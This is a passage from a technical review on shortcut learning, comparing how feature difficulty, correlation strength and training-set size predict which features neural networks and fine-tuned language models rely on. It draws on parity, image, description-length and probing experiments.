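The same pattern appeared in images that paired a truck or car with a simpler object. Qiu and colleagues kept the shortcut's correlation with the label fixed (*p* = 0.95) and tested three shortcuts of increasing difficulty: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and pictures of dresses and coats. The harder shortcuts did less damage to the networks' final performance.

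### Why the shortcut delays the core feature

Difficulty affects the start of training. For one type of hidden unit, Qiu and colleagues calculate how strongly the first gradient distinguishes a feature's bits from irrelevant ones. For the shortcut, this signal is proportional to the correlation, 2*p* − 1, but shrinks rapidly as the number of bits in the parity grows. With 21 input bits and *p* = 0.9, by their formula, the signal for a 4-bit shortcut is about 16 times as strong as for a 10-bit core feature, even though the core feature has the higher correlation.

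Correlation has its main effect once the network has learned the shortcut. As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut's contribution levels off when the network assigns probability *p* to the label that the shortcut indicates. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient for learning the core feature is then

4*p*(1 − *p*)

times what it would be if the shortcut were uninformative.

| Shortcut's predictivity *p* | Gradient left for the core feature | Slowdown if time is inversely proportional |
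|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96% | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4% | 25 times |

This curve may be enough to explain the apparent threshold near 0.8, because the factor changes slowly at first and then quickly. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain *p*, and strong shortcuts are hard to unlearn. By their formula, the initial gradient of an 8-bit shortcut exceeds that of a 10-bit core feature above about *p* = 0.82, but a 4-bit shortcut's does so above about 0.52. The first cause can therefore produce a threshold near 0.8 only when the features are similar in difficulty.

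A simpler shortcut delays learning of the core feature for longer because the network learns the shortcut sooner, which reduces the core feature's gradient sooner. Difficulty and correlation strength therefore interact. A shortcut that is too hard to learn early causes little delay at first, however high its correlation, and an easy shortcut with *p* near 0.5 leaves the core feature's gradient almost unchanged.

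The order of learning is less clear for staircases. With a 7-bit shortcut, a 14-bit core feature and *p* = 0.9, the network learned parts of both at the same time. The first bit of each staircase correlates with the label on its own, so the network can start learning the core feature before it finishes learning the shortcut.

### The shortcut remains in the network

Late in training, most hidden units in the Boolean experiments had specialised. Some kept large weights on the shortcut's bits, while others gradually developed weights on the core feature's bits. Qiu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a unit dominated by the shortcut stops receiving gradient towards the core feature. They suggest that a small network could run out of units and never learn the core feature.

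Once the network has learned both features, the size of the shortcut's contribution depends on *p*. Let *m*_c and *m*ₛ be the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut to the output. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

*p* log(1 + e^(−*m*_c − *m*ₛ)) + (1 − *p*) log(1 + e^(−*m*_c + *m*ₛ)).

For *p* = 0.9, the best value of *m*ₛ is 2.20 before the network has learned any of the core feature and 1.28 when *m*_c = 2. Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero as *m*_c goes to infinity, but minimising their loss gives a limit of 1.10, half the starting value. The shortcut should therefore persist even more than they claim. Once *m*_c is larger than *m*ₛ, the shortcut no longer determines the network's answers, but it still makes the network less confident when the two features predict different labels.

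In the experiments, a linear classifier could still decode a strongly correlated shortcut after long training, even with regularization. When *p* was about 0.6, the shortcut became less decodable as the network learned the core feature.

The evidence for separate subnetworks is weaker in images. Qiu and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 to predict each feature and counted the units that received substantial weights.

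| Dataset | Units for the core feature | Units for the shortcut | Units shared | Shared units expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Truck or car with simpler object | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

The last column assumes two random selections from the layer's 2,048 units. The overlaps are small, but no smaller than expected by chance, so the counts don't show that training separated the features. Removing the shared units did little harm, which shows only that the network can work without them. The Boolean experiments are better evidence, because the researchers could follow each unit's weights on the original bits.

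*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer, and found that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the core feature.

### Repairs that assume an easy shortcut

If the core feature is still represented at the final layer, retraining only that layer on balanced data can reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues measured the average final-layer weights of the two groups of units before and after this retraining.

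| Final layer | Core-to-shortcut weight ratio, parities | Core-to-shortcut weight ratio, staircases |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Retrained on the original data | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 57 | 17 |

Retraining helped most early in training, when the network had started to learn the core feature but still relied heavily on the shortcut. Retraining can't restore a feature that the earlier layers don't compute. In a harder staircase task, with a 10-bit shortcut, a 14-bit core feature and 60,000 examples, balanced retraining raised the correlation with the core feature from 0.56 to 0.62, while a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76. In a hard image task, where cats and dogs were the core feature and trucks and cars the shortcut, the correlation rose from 0.375 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for balanced training. *On Measuring Localization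 of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that later layers can lose the core feature, which suggests one reason for such a gap.

Other repairs don't require anyone to label the shortcut. In Just Train Twice, for example, researchers train a network briefly, find the examples it gets wrong and give them more weight in a second round of training. The method assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature, and so gets examples wrong where the shortcut fails.

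These methods worked on parities, coloured digits and Waterbirds, where Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut dominated early training, but failed on the two hard tasks. The researchers scored each method by dividing the number of exceptions it correctly identified by the number of examples in either the predicted or the true group of exceptions. On the hard tasks, the best score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point. After the second round of training, accuracy on the worst group was only 42% for the staircases and 53% for the images, where chance is 50%. Many benchmarks have shortcuts that are much easier than their core features, so they may make these methods look more reliable than they are.

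### Testing agreement and covariance

The two sets of experiments include cases where agreement and covariance lead to different predictions. The covariances below follow from how the researchers generated the data. For staircases, the table gives the covariance of each feature's first bit.

| Shortcut and core feature | Agreement (2*p* − 1) | Covariance with the label | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
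| Amplification 64 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 66 and 1.3 | Overused the shortcut |
| Parities of 4 and 10 bits | 0.8 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Learned the shortcut first |
| Staircases of 7 and 14 bits | 0.8 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.21 | Learned both at the same time |

The core feature has the highest agreement in every row, so agreement doesn't capture the effects of amplification or computation. But the feature with the highest agreement was the one that Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned to follow, given unlimited new examples. Agreement may therefore predict which feature a network follows at the end of training better than it predicts the order of learning, although how far this holds depends on the amount of data.

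Covariance is a better predictor. It is higher for the amplified shortcut and nearly equal for the staircases, which is consistent with the overlap in learning. In the circle and square images, a larger circle covers any given pixel more often, so the covariance between pixel colours and the label also grows with the circle's size. But covariance depends only on the data, and linear and nonlinear networks had different biases on the same data, as did shallow and deep ones. Covariance can therefore help predict the direction of a bias, but not its strength in a particular network.

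Covariance can't rank the parities at all, because it is zero for every input bit, but the network learned the shorter parity first.

Nesting creates a similar problem, though the evidence is less conclusive. Hermann and colleagues' random layers leave a feature's predictivity unchanged, and the covariance αμ does not depend on them because it is set only by the amplification and the class centre. But covariance measured in the final input coordinates could still fall, because each extra layer may make a steady relationship with the label irregular. Covariance would then capture part of the effect of nesting. The parities avoid this ambiguity because their covariances are exactly zero.

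As in the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, difficulty and correlation strength measured on the raw data cannot account for the effect of starting weights. Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet resisted shortcuts across a range of difficulties and correlations, while networks that started from random weights failed to learn the birds in Waterbirds at all.

### When correlation is good enough

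Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary both factors in the same experiment. LaBonte and Muthukumar changed how often the shortcut failed, but always compared a single bit with an XOR. Lim and colleagues varied patch size and correlation in separate tests, and found that both factors raised their measure of availability. They acknowledge that the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after the first one.

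Paren's experiments with competing parities are the main exception. Given enough data, both networks used the more predictive feature, but both parities were short enough for the networks to learn. Difficulty may therefore matter less when the network can learn every feature in the available training.

Correlation is also an adequate proxy when the features are equally difficult. In Michaud and colleagues' 500 three-bit parity tasks, frequency largely determined the order of learning, and in Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, covariance determined which features received more capacity. The same should hold for two directly readable features of equal size, or for two parities of equal length in the same network. Outside artificial datasets, though, researchers can't tell from two features' correlations with the label whether they are equally difficult, so they have to measure difficulty first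 or train a network and see which feature it uses.

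## How does the amount of training data change the choice?

With 256 training examples, Hermann and Lampinen's network favoured a linear feature over a more predictive XOR. With at least 80,000 examples, Paren's networks used the more predictive of two parities. Marty and colleagues explain such differences by treating learning as data compression. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, so using it shortens the total description only when there are enough labels to predict. They use this to calculate the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another.

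### The cost of describing the labels

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of *N* examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a predictor, such as "red means 1", and then send whatever the receiver still needs to work out each label. The total cost in bits is

L + N(H + D)

where *L* is the length of the predictor's description. *H* is the average number of bits per label that even the best possible predictor would leave to send, and *D* is the average number of extra bits that this predictor leaves. *H* is the same for every predictor, so only L + ND matters in a comparison.

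Let predictor 1 be simple and predictor 2 complex but more accurate, so that L₂ is larger than L₁ and D₂ is smaller than D₁. Their costs are equal when L₁ + ND₁ = L₂ + ND₂, which gives

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Suppose the simple predictor takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 extra bits per label, while the complex one takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.03. Then N* is 1,800/0.27, or about 6,700 examples.

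| Training examples | Cost of simple predictor (bits) | Cost of complex predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,030 |
| 6,667 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 20,000 | 6,200 | 2,600 |

Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network behaves like the predictor with the shortest total description length. Ordinary training doesn't calculate description lengths, so this is a hypothesis about which feature the network ends up using, not how training produces that result.

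With very few examples, sending the labels without a predictor takes the fewest bits. If the labels are balanced and the inputs fully determine them, sending each label directly takes 1 bit, and the total is smaller than with the simple predictor up to about 290 examples. For a network, sending the labels directly corresponds to memorising them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) had already proposed a similar threshold, a critical dataset size above which a general solution is more efficient than memorising.

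### What moves the crossover

N* is the gap in difficulty divided by the gap in predictive power. In the illustration, doubling the complex predictor's description to 4,000 bits moves the crossover from 6,700 to about 14,000 examples. Improving the simple predictor so that it leaves only 0.10 extra bits per label moves the crossover to about 26,000. If both predict equally well, the complex one never becomes worthwhile. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored harder features when an easier one predicted the labels perfectly.

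We can calculate *D* from a feature's predictivity. A predictor that uses only a balanced two-valued feature with predictivity *p* leaves −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of uncertainty per label. In the table, we assume that the complex feature predicts every label correctly and takes 1,800 more bits to describe.

| Predictivity of simple feature | Correlation with label | Bits left per label | Crossover (examples) |
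|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 2,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 3,800 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 6,300 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 22,300 |

Here, as in language models, the number of exceptions matters as well as their share. A shortcut that fails 1% of the time has 10 exceptions in 1,000 examples, which is too few to justify a long description, but it has 1,000 exceptions in 100,000 examples, which may be enough.

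Difficulty and correlation strength are both measured in bits, but they are separate terms, and the size of the dataset determines how much each one counts. With unlimited data, the description length becomes negligible and the network always learns the more predictive feature, as the agreement reading of the correlation-strength view predicts. The network can learn the easier feature despite its weaker correlation when there is little data.

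Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on a linear feature with a predictivity of 0.8 when the XOR had a predictivity of 0.9. By the formula, using the XOR would have saved about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits over 256 examples. The result therefore fits the account only if the XOR's complexity is at least 65 bits greater than the linear feature's. Yet specifying which of the 120 possible pairs of bits the XOR uses takes only 7 bits. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with 40,000 examples, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of them, so switching to a perfect 7-slab would have saved about 4,000 bits. The networks didn't switch, so the slab's complexity would have to exceed the linear coordinate's by more than that. These complexities must reflect how hard each feature is for the network to learn, not the length of the shortest description a programmer could write.

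### Measuring description length by training

Marty and colleagues measure these description lengths with prequential coding, in which a network predicts each label after training on the ones before it. Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied this method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on each label in turn, so the receiver ends up with the trained network even though the sender never transmits its weights. Blier and Ollivier used this method to compress the labels of the MNIST digits to about 4,100 bits, or 2% of their original size.

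That total covers both the labels and the network, so Marty and colleagues subtract what the finished network would have needed. On a plot of the network's loss on new examples against the number of training examples, the remainder is the area between the curve and its final level.

The idea that this area measures the description length of a network began as an intuition. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of it. On average, the area is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short descriptions to weights that training often produces. The proof applies to networks that fit nearly all their training labels. The result can fail for networks that underfit, and in the paper's experiments three badly underfitted networks had a negative area, which can't be a length. So the proof may not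 cover a network that has only a 75% accurate colour to learn from.

The amount of data needed to change the choice also depends on the learner. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares a noisy copy of the label with raw bits whose parity gives the label exactly. The noisy copy gives the shorter code for small datasets and the raw bits for large ones. The paper's learner finds the parity by Gaussian elimination, so with 100 input bits it needs about 100 labels, which take about 100 bits to encode. After about 140 examples, the raw bits should therefore give a shorter code than a noisy copy that is right 80% of the time. If a network trained by gradient descent needed a million examples to find the same parity, encoding those labels would take about a million bits and the crossover would come at about 1.4 million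 examples, even though the data and all their correlations were the same.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test the account, Marty and colleagues built images with three adjustable properties. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, digits with label 1 are red and the others are green, and in the second the colours are reversed. A watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge, identifies the environment.

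The researchers flipped some labels to make the digit's shape less predictive, and made the two environments more equally common so that colour was less predictive. They set the watermark's difficulty by giving each environment its own bank of *K* random patterns. A network has to memorise all 2*K* patterns to use the watermarks.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler feature | Colour, matching 75% of labels | Digit shape, matching 85% of labels |
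| More complex feature | Digit shape, matching every label | Colour and watermark together, matching every label |
| Feature that still works in new environments | Digit shape | Digit shape |

In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, so neither colour nor the watermark correlates with the label on its own. The watermark shows which environment the image comes from, and the environment determines what the colour means. The complex feature is therefore an XOR of colour and environment, and learning it also requires recognising 100 patterns.

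For each dataset size, the researchers trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, starting from random weights. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the complex feature in the test images starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the simple one. The predicted switch comes from networks trained on data in which only one kind of feature was informative.

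In both scenarios, the networks switched close to the predicted training set size. Across different levels of noise and watermark difficulty, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. When the simpler feature, whether colour or digit shape, was made noisier, the networks switched at a smaller training set size. By the same formula, making the complex feature noisier should make them switch at a larger one.

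The paper is inconsistent about how watermark difficulty affects the switch. The main text says that a larger bank of patterns delays the switch, but the plot's caption says that greater complexity makes it happen earlier. According to Marty and colleagues' published code, the plot varies only the bank size. A larger bank increases L₂ and therefore N*, so the main text agrees with the theory and the caption is probably a mistake.

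A high correlation doesn't show that networks minimise total description length, because they might simply use whichever feature gives the lower loss when learned alone from the same number of examples. Suppose a network trained on the complex feature alone guesses at even odds until it has 2,000 examples and then leaves 0.03 bits per label. Its description length is about 2,000 bits, so in the earlier illustration the switch would come near 6,700 examples under the compression account but at 2,000 under the simpler rule. Both rules use the same learning curves, so their predictions would tend to rise and fall together. Marty and colleagues' points also lie near the line where predicted and observed sizes are equal, which is better evidence for their account than the correlation.

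### When more data makes a network less reliable

More data moves the network from an unreliable shortcut to the digit's shape in Scenario A, but away from the shape in Scenario B. In Scenario B, reliance on the shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned to use the watermarks. They became more accurate on data from the same source, but the new rule fails when the watermarks or colours are different.

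The account has no term for reliability, so any complex feature that improves predictions on the training distribution eventually saves more bits than it takes to describe as the dataset grows. Suppose we add to the earlier illustration a third predictor that takes 20,000 bits to describe, leaves no extra bits and works only in the training environments. If the 2,000-bit predictor is the robust one, it needs the fewest total bits between about 6,700 and 600,000 examples. If the third predictor took fewer than 2,200 bits to describe, the robust one would not need the fewest total bits at any dataset size.

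*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal in transformers. In one experiment, each training sequence listed balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model had to predict the next ball. It could estimate the urn's proportions from the draws, which works for any urn, or memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls came from. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers at first estimated the proportions from the draws. With more training they moved to memorising, which predicts better for the training urns but worse for new ones.

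Their formula for the time of the change is

N* = [complexity gap / (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1 − α))

where *N* counts training steps, each with new sequences, and α and γ are constants fitted to the transformers' predictions. With α = 0 and γ = 1, it has the same form as Marty and colleagues' formula. A positive α means that evidence builds up more slowly than the data, so the change comes later. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple N*. Adding urns makes memorising more complex, and the change did come disproportionately later.

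### Partly learned and mixed features

A network can learn a rough version of a complex feature before it learns the whole. Marty and colleagues therefore cut each learning curve short at many points and treat the network at each point as another candidate, with a shorter description but more bits per label. Suppose a rough version of the complex predictor takes 600 bits and leaves 0.15 extra bits per label. It overtakes the simple predictor at about 2,700 examples, and the full version overtakes it at about 11,700. The network therefore switches to the complex feature much earlier than the 6,700 examples calculated from the finished predictors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly predicts that a learner with limited computation can extract more structure as the dataset grows.

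No candidate in Marty and colleagues' theory combines competing features, so the ideal learner switches abruptly from one to the other. Their real networks shifted gradually and used some of both features around the crossover. Most real tasks have several partly predictive features, and the best predictor may combine them at every dataset size. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the abrupt switch by averaging two predictors, with weights that change smoothly during training. Their model closely matched the transformers' behaviour, but it also includes only two predictors.

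Marty and colleagues' formula also leaves out training time. They trained each network until it stopped improving. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger dataset doesn't always help, and more varied data slowed Paren's transformer.

### Difficulty still has to come from the network

Marty and colleagues measured each feature on its own and then predicted what would happen when features competed, so their test is less circular than one that uses a measure fitted to the results it is meant to explain. But they had to train the same kind of network many times to get the description lengths, so they didn't predict difficulty from the data alone. This training took so much compute that they were limited to small networks and simple images.

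Wurgaft and colleagues come closer to an independent measure. They wrote code for each strategy, ran the code and its data through standard compression programs and used the smallest compressed size as the strategy's complexity. However, they then raised this size to a power β, fitted to the transformers' behaviour. Wider transformers had a smaller β and memorised more. The same compressed size therefore counts less against a strategy in a network with more capacity.

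The starting weights matter too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that explicitly depends on them and on the training algorithm. If pretraining supplied 1,500 of the complex predictor's 2,000 bits in the illustration and left the simple predictor's bit count unchanged, the crossover would fall from 6,700 examples to about 1,100. This could help explain why pretrained networks resisted shortcuts in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

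## Can one strength rating per feature predict what a language model learns?

A pretrained language model already has many features that a small network would have to build from scratch, because it has learned to predict words in a huge amount of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. If a feature's difficulty depends on what the network can already do, we should be able to measure that difficulty in the pretrained model and use it to predict which features the fine-tuned model will depend on.

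### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from an apparent contradiction in BERT, a 2018 language model. A probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. But after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". It relied on whether the two sentences shared the same words, which gave the right answer for only 90% of the training examples with such overlap.

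They proposed that a model's use of a feature depends on how extractable the feature is after pretraining and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. To vary the evidence, they used a target feature *t* that always matches the label and a spurious feature *s*. The initial training set contained equal numbers of examples with both features (label 1) and with neither (label 0). They then replaced a fraction *r* of these examples, from 0 to 50%, with examples that had *s* but not *t* (label 0).

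The target always has a correlation of 1 with the label, while the spurious feature's correlation is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), which is 0.82 when *r* is 10% and 0.33 when *r* is 50%. The simpler formula 2*p* − 1 doesn't apply because the added examples make the features' two values unequally common. If strength means agreement with the label, the features are tied at *r* = 0 and the target is stronger at every higher value.

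Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by description length, using the prequential coding that Marty and colleagues later applied to images. Lovering's team called this probing, but they let all the model's weights change, so they measured how quickly the model could learn a feature, not whether a linear probe could read it. Relative extractability is the description length of *s* divided by that of *t*, so a value above 1 means the target, *t*, is easier to extract.

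### How much evidence a hard feature needs

The first experiment used a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The inputs were 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the number 2 appeared. This feature's description length was about 400 bits.

| Target feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
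| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

Sending 200,000 labels directly would take only 200,000 bits. The last two values exceed that because the classifiers overfitted when they had few examples, so the figures are better read as a ranking than as true lengths.

When the target feature was the number 1, the network made no errors once 200 training examples (0.1%) contradicted the spurious feature. It still made errors when the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, even with a large share of training examples contradicting the spurious feature.

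Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. In one dataset, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" removes only the target. They tested 20 such pairs of features, each with an initial training set of 2,000 sentences.

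For each pair, they found the smallest *r* at which the model classified test sentences almost perfectly. The table gives the rank correlation between that value and each measure of extractability.

| Model | Relative extractability | Description length of *s* alone | Description length of *t* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
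| Recurrent network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative values in the first column mean that models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's difficulty predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did, but the target's difficulty predicted very little.

When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models learned the target even at *r* = 0. Both features match every label at that value, so agreement with the labels doesn't predict which one a model will learn. Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown extractability causes a model to use a feature. To test that, researchers would have to change a feature's extractability, perhaps by training the model on a related task first, and see whether the model's use of the feature changes too.

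*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later reported the same bias in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs instead of from correct answers. However, how easily a feature can be extracted after fine-tuning does not measure how much the model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which also used description length, reported that methods meant to stop a model from relying on a bias made that bias easier to extract.

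### Thirty-seven features in pairs

The fitted ratings above come from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author designed the experiments and had AI systems do much of the work, partly using an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Each contest uses two features with two values each, which give four kinds of passage. The classifier trains on two kinds and has to classify the other two.

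| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, class Y |

A classifier that puts Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y has learned to sort text by language. The opposite assignment would show that it had learned to recognise code. In this comparison, the fine-tuned model learned to sort by language.

The 37 features included writing style, grammar, subject matter, lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and marks such as a random string. They form 666 pairs, of which the author could build 663. Each pair gives two contests, for a total of 1,326, because the features can be matched either way. For example, the classifier can train on Spanish code and English prose, or on English code and Spanish prose.

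Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each passage for both features separately. The two classes drew on the same topics, so topic couldn't reveal the label. The author then trained three classifiers based on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters:

- A fine-tuned version of the whole model, which reads the passage and answers X or Y.
- A linear probe on the activations averaged over the passage.
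- A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### From contests to ratings

The margin of a contest is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of test passage, in favour of the answer that feature A indicates. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, measured in nats. A margin of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. The author fitted a rating *S* to each feature so that

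margin of A over B ≈ *S*(A) − *S*(B).

This equation requires the margins to add up. If language has a margin of 6 nats over code, and code has a margin of 3 nats over hedging (whether the writer expresses doubt), the ratings predict a margin of 9 nats for language over hedging. Only differences between ratings matter, so 36 free numbers must account for the margins of all 663 pairs.

To test the ratings, the author repeatedly fitted them to every pair but one and predicted the pair left out.

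| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in held-out margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Held-out winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows, so the results are far from random. Passage length predicted only 53% of the winners, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance.

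The ratings also carried over to four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from other developers. Across models, the rank correlation was 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, so the agreement doesn't show that the ratings are properties of the features themselves.

Strength ratings differed more between methods than between models. The rank correlation between probe ratings and fine-tuning ratings was only 0.63, so each feature needs a separate rating for each method.

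### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For a probe, the post derives the ratings from the geometry of the activations. Let *a* and *b* be the values of features A and B, each −1 or +1. Suppose each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed amount, so that the activations are

h = h₀ + *a*u + *b*v,

where h₀ is a baseline and u and v are the directions in which A and B shift the activations. The derivation then takes three steps.

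1. In training, class X has *a* = *b* = +1 and class Y has *a* = *b* = −1. The average activations of the two classes are h₀ + u + v and h₀ − u − v.
2. A strongly regularized linear probe points roughly along the difference between these averages, which is the direction u + v.
3. A test passage with *a* = +1 and *b* = −1 lies at u − v from the baseline. Its score is

(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖².

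The terms that involve both u and v cancel. If u is longer than v, the score is positive and the probe predicts class X, as feature A indicates. For the other kind of test passage, *a* and *b* both change sign, which reverses the sign of the score, so the probe again predicts the class that feature A indicates.

The mean activation difference for A is the average activation when *a* = +1 minus the average when *a* = −1, which equals 2u if B is balanced. A probe therefore follows the feature with the larger difference, and each feature's rating is proportional to the square of its difference.

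This also explains why one number per feature is enough. If three features shift the activations by lengths of 3, 2 and 1, their ratings are the squares of those lengths, 9, 4 and 1. The margin between the first and the third is 8, the sum of the other two margins, 5 and 3, regardless of the angles between the shifts.

In the experiments, mean activation difference matched the probe ratings well, even for odd features such as text in capitals. The match isn't exact, because real features don't simply add together and averaging over a passage discards word order. The ratings also depend on the layer. The language feature was relatively strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones. The presence of an argument showed the opposite pattern.

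The derivation supports interpreting correlation strength as covariance, but only if we measure covariance using the model's activations. With balanced features, u is the covariance between the activations and feature A. The probe relies more on the feature with the larger covariance, just as a linear network relies more on the feature with the larger amplitude in its input. But here the amplitude comes from the pretrained model, whose activations may overrepresent simple features, as those of Lampinen and colleagues' small networks did.

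### Why fine-tuning is harder to predict

A probe can only combine existing activations, but fine-tuning changes how the model computes them. Suppose the word "walnut" appears only in class X passages, once per passage. It may barely change the activations when they are averaged over the whole passage, but a fine-tuned transformer can learn to attend to the word and carry the information to the end of the prompt.

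The results fit this explanation. Many of the inserted marks had higher fine-tuning ratings than their average effect on the activations would suggest. The fine-tuning ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the size of the activation difference just before the answer, compared with 0.63 for the difference averaged over the passage. The author suspects attention is responsible but could not establish the cause.

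The same algebra could apply to fine-tuning if the weights changed only slightly. The relevant shifts would then be in the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, rather than in the activations. These gradients determine the neural tangent kernel. The post doesn't measure them, so we don't know whether they would predict the fine-tuning ratings better.

### Do the ratings explain difficulty?

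Both features match every label in a basic contest, so correlation with the fine-tuning labels can't predict the winner. Correlations in the pretraining text could still matter, because they helped shape the activations, but the author did not measure them.

Even when the fit leaves out the pair being predicted, each feature's rating summarises its results in about 35 other pairs. The method can predict the result of a new pairing between two features it has already rated, but it can't rate a 38th feature without training classifiers on it. To that extent, the ratings describe which features win without explaining why.

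Researchers can calculate mean activation difference from the pretrained model without running any contests, and for probes it largely replaces the ratings. It is closer to a measure of availability than of difficulty, since a feature can produce a large shift because it is simple, because it was common in pretraining or because it affects every word of the passage.

The highest-rated features included language and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters. Both affect the whole passage, while a lie may take up one sentence. The author therefore rewrote passages to make the losing feature more intense. In one, every sentence about the tides was false, including a claim that Emperor Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The passage was also unemotional. A classifier trained on passages that were either emotional and false or unemotional and true still labelled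 it by its tone.

Intensifying the features that could be intensified moved fine-tuning margins by about 3.7 nats on average and probe margins by about 0.2. Clear fine-tuning contests had margins of 10 to 30 nats, so their winners rarely changed, but 58% of near-ties changed winner. Only one of 663 probe contests did. How much of the text shows a feature therefore explains only a small part of the ratings.

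Lovering and colleagues' description lengths measure difficulty more directly, because they come from training on each feature separately. The post doesn't report description lengths for its 37 features, so it is unclear how closely the ratings follow difficulty.

### The number of counterexamples

The author also added counterexamples, which are passages where the two features disagree and the label follows the weaker one. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the training set.

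A feature's correlation with the label depends only on the fraction of passages that are counterexamples. With 50 counterexamples among 1,000 passages, the stronger feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. With 50 among 10,000, the correlation is 0.99. If correlation determined what the model learns, the same 50 passages should have much less effect in the larger dataset.

Marty and colleagues' compression account comes closer. A rule that predicts every label would save about 286 bits compared with the stronger feature in the smaller dataset and about 454 bits in the larger one, according to the formula for the bits left per label. The saving depends mostly on the number of exceptions, but it isn't constant.

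Lovering and colleagues could not separate the number of contradicting examples from their rate, because the two rose together in each experiment. A rate of 0.1% meant 200 contradicting examples among the number sequences but about two among the English sentences.

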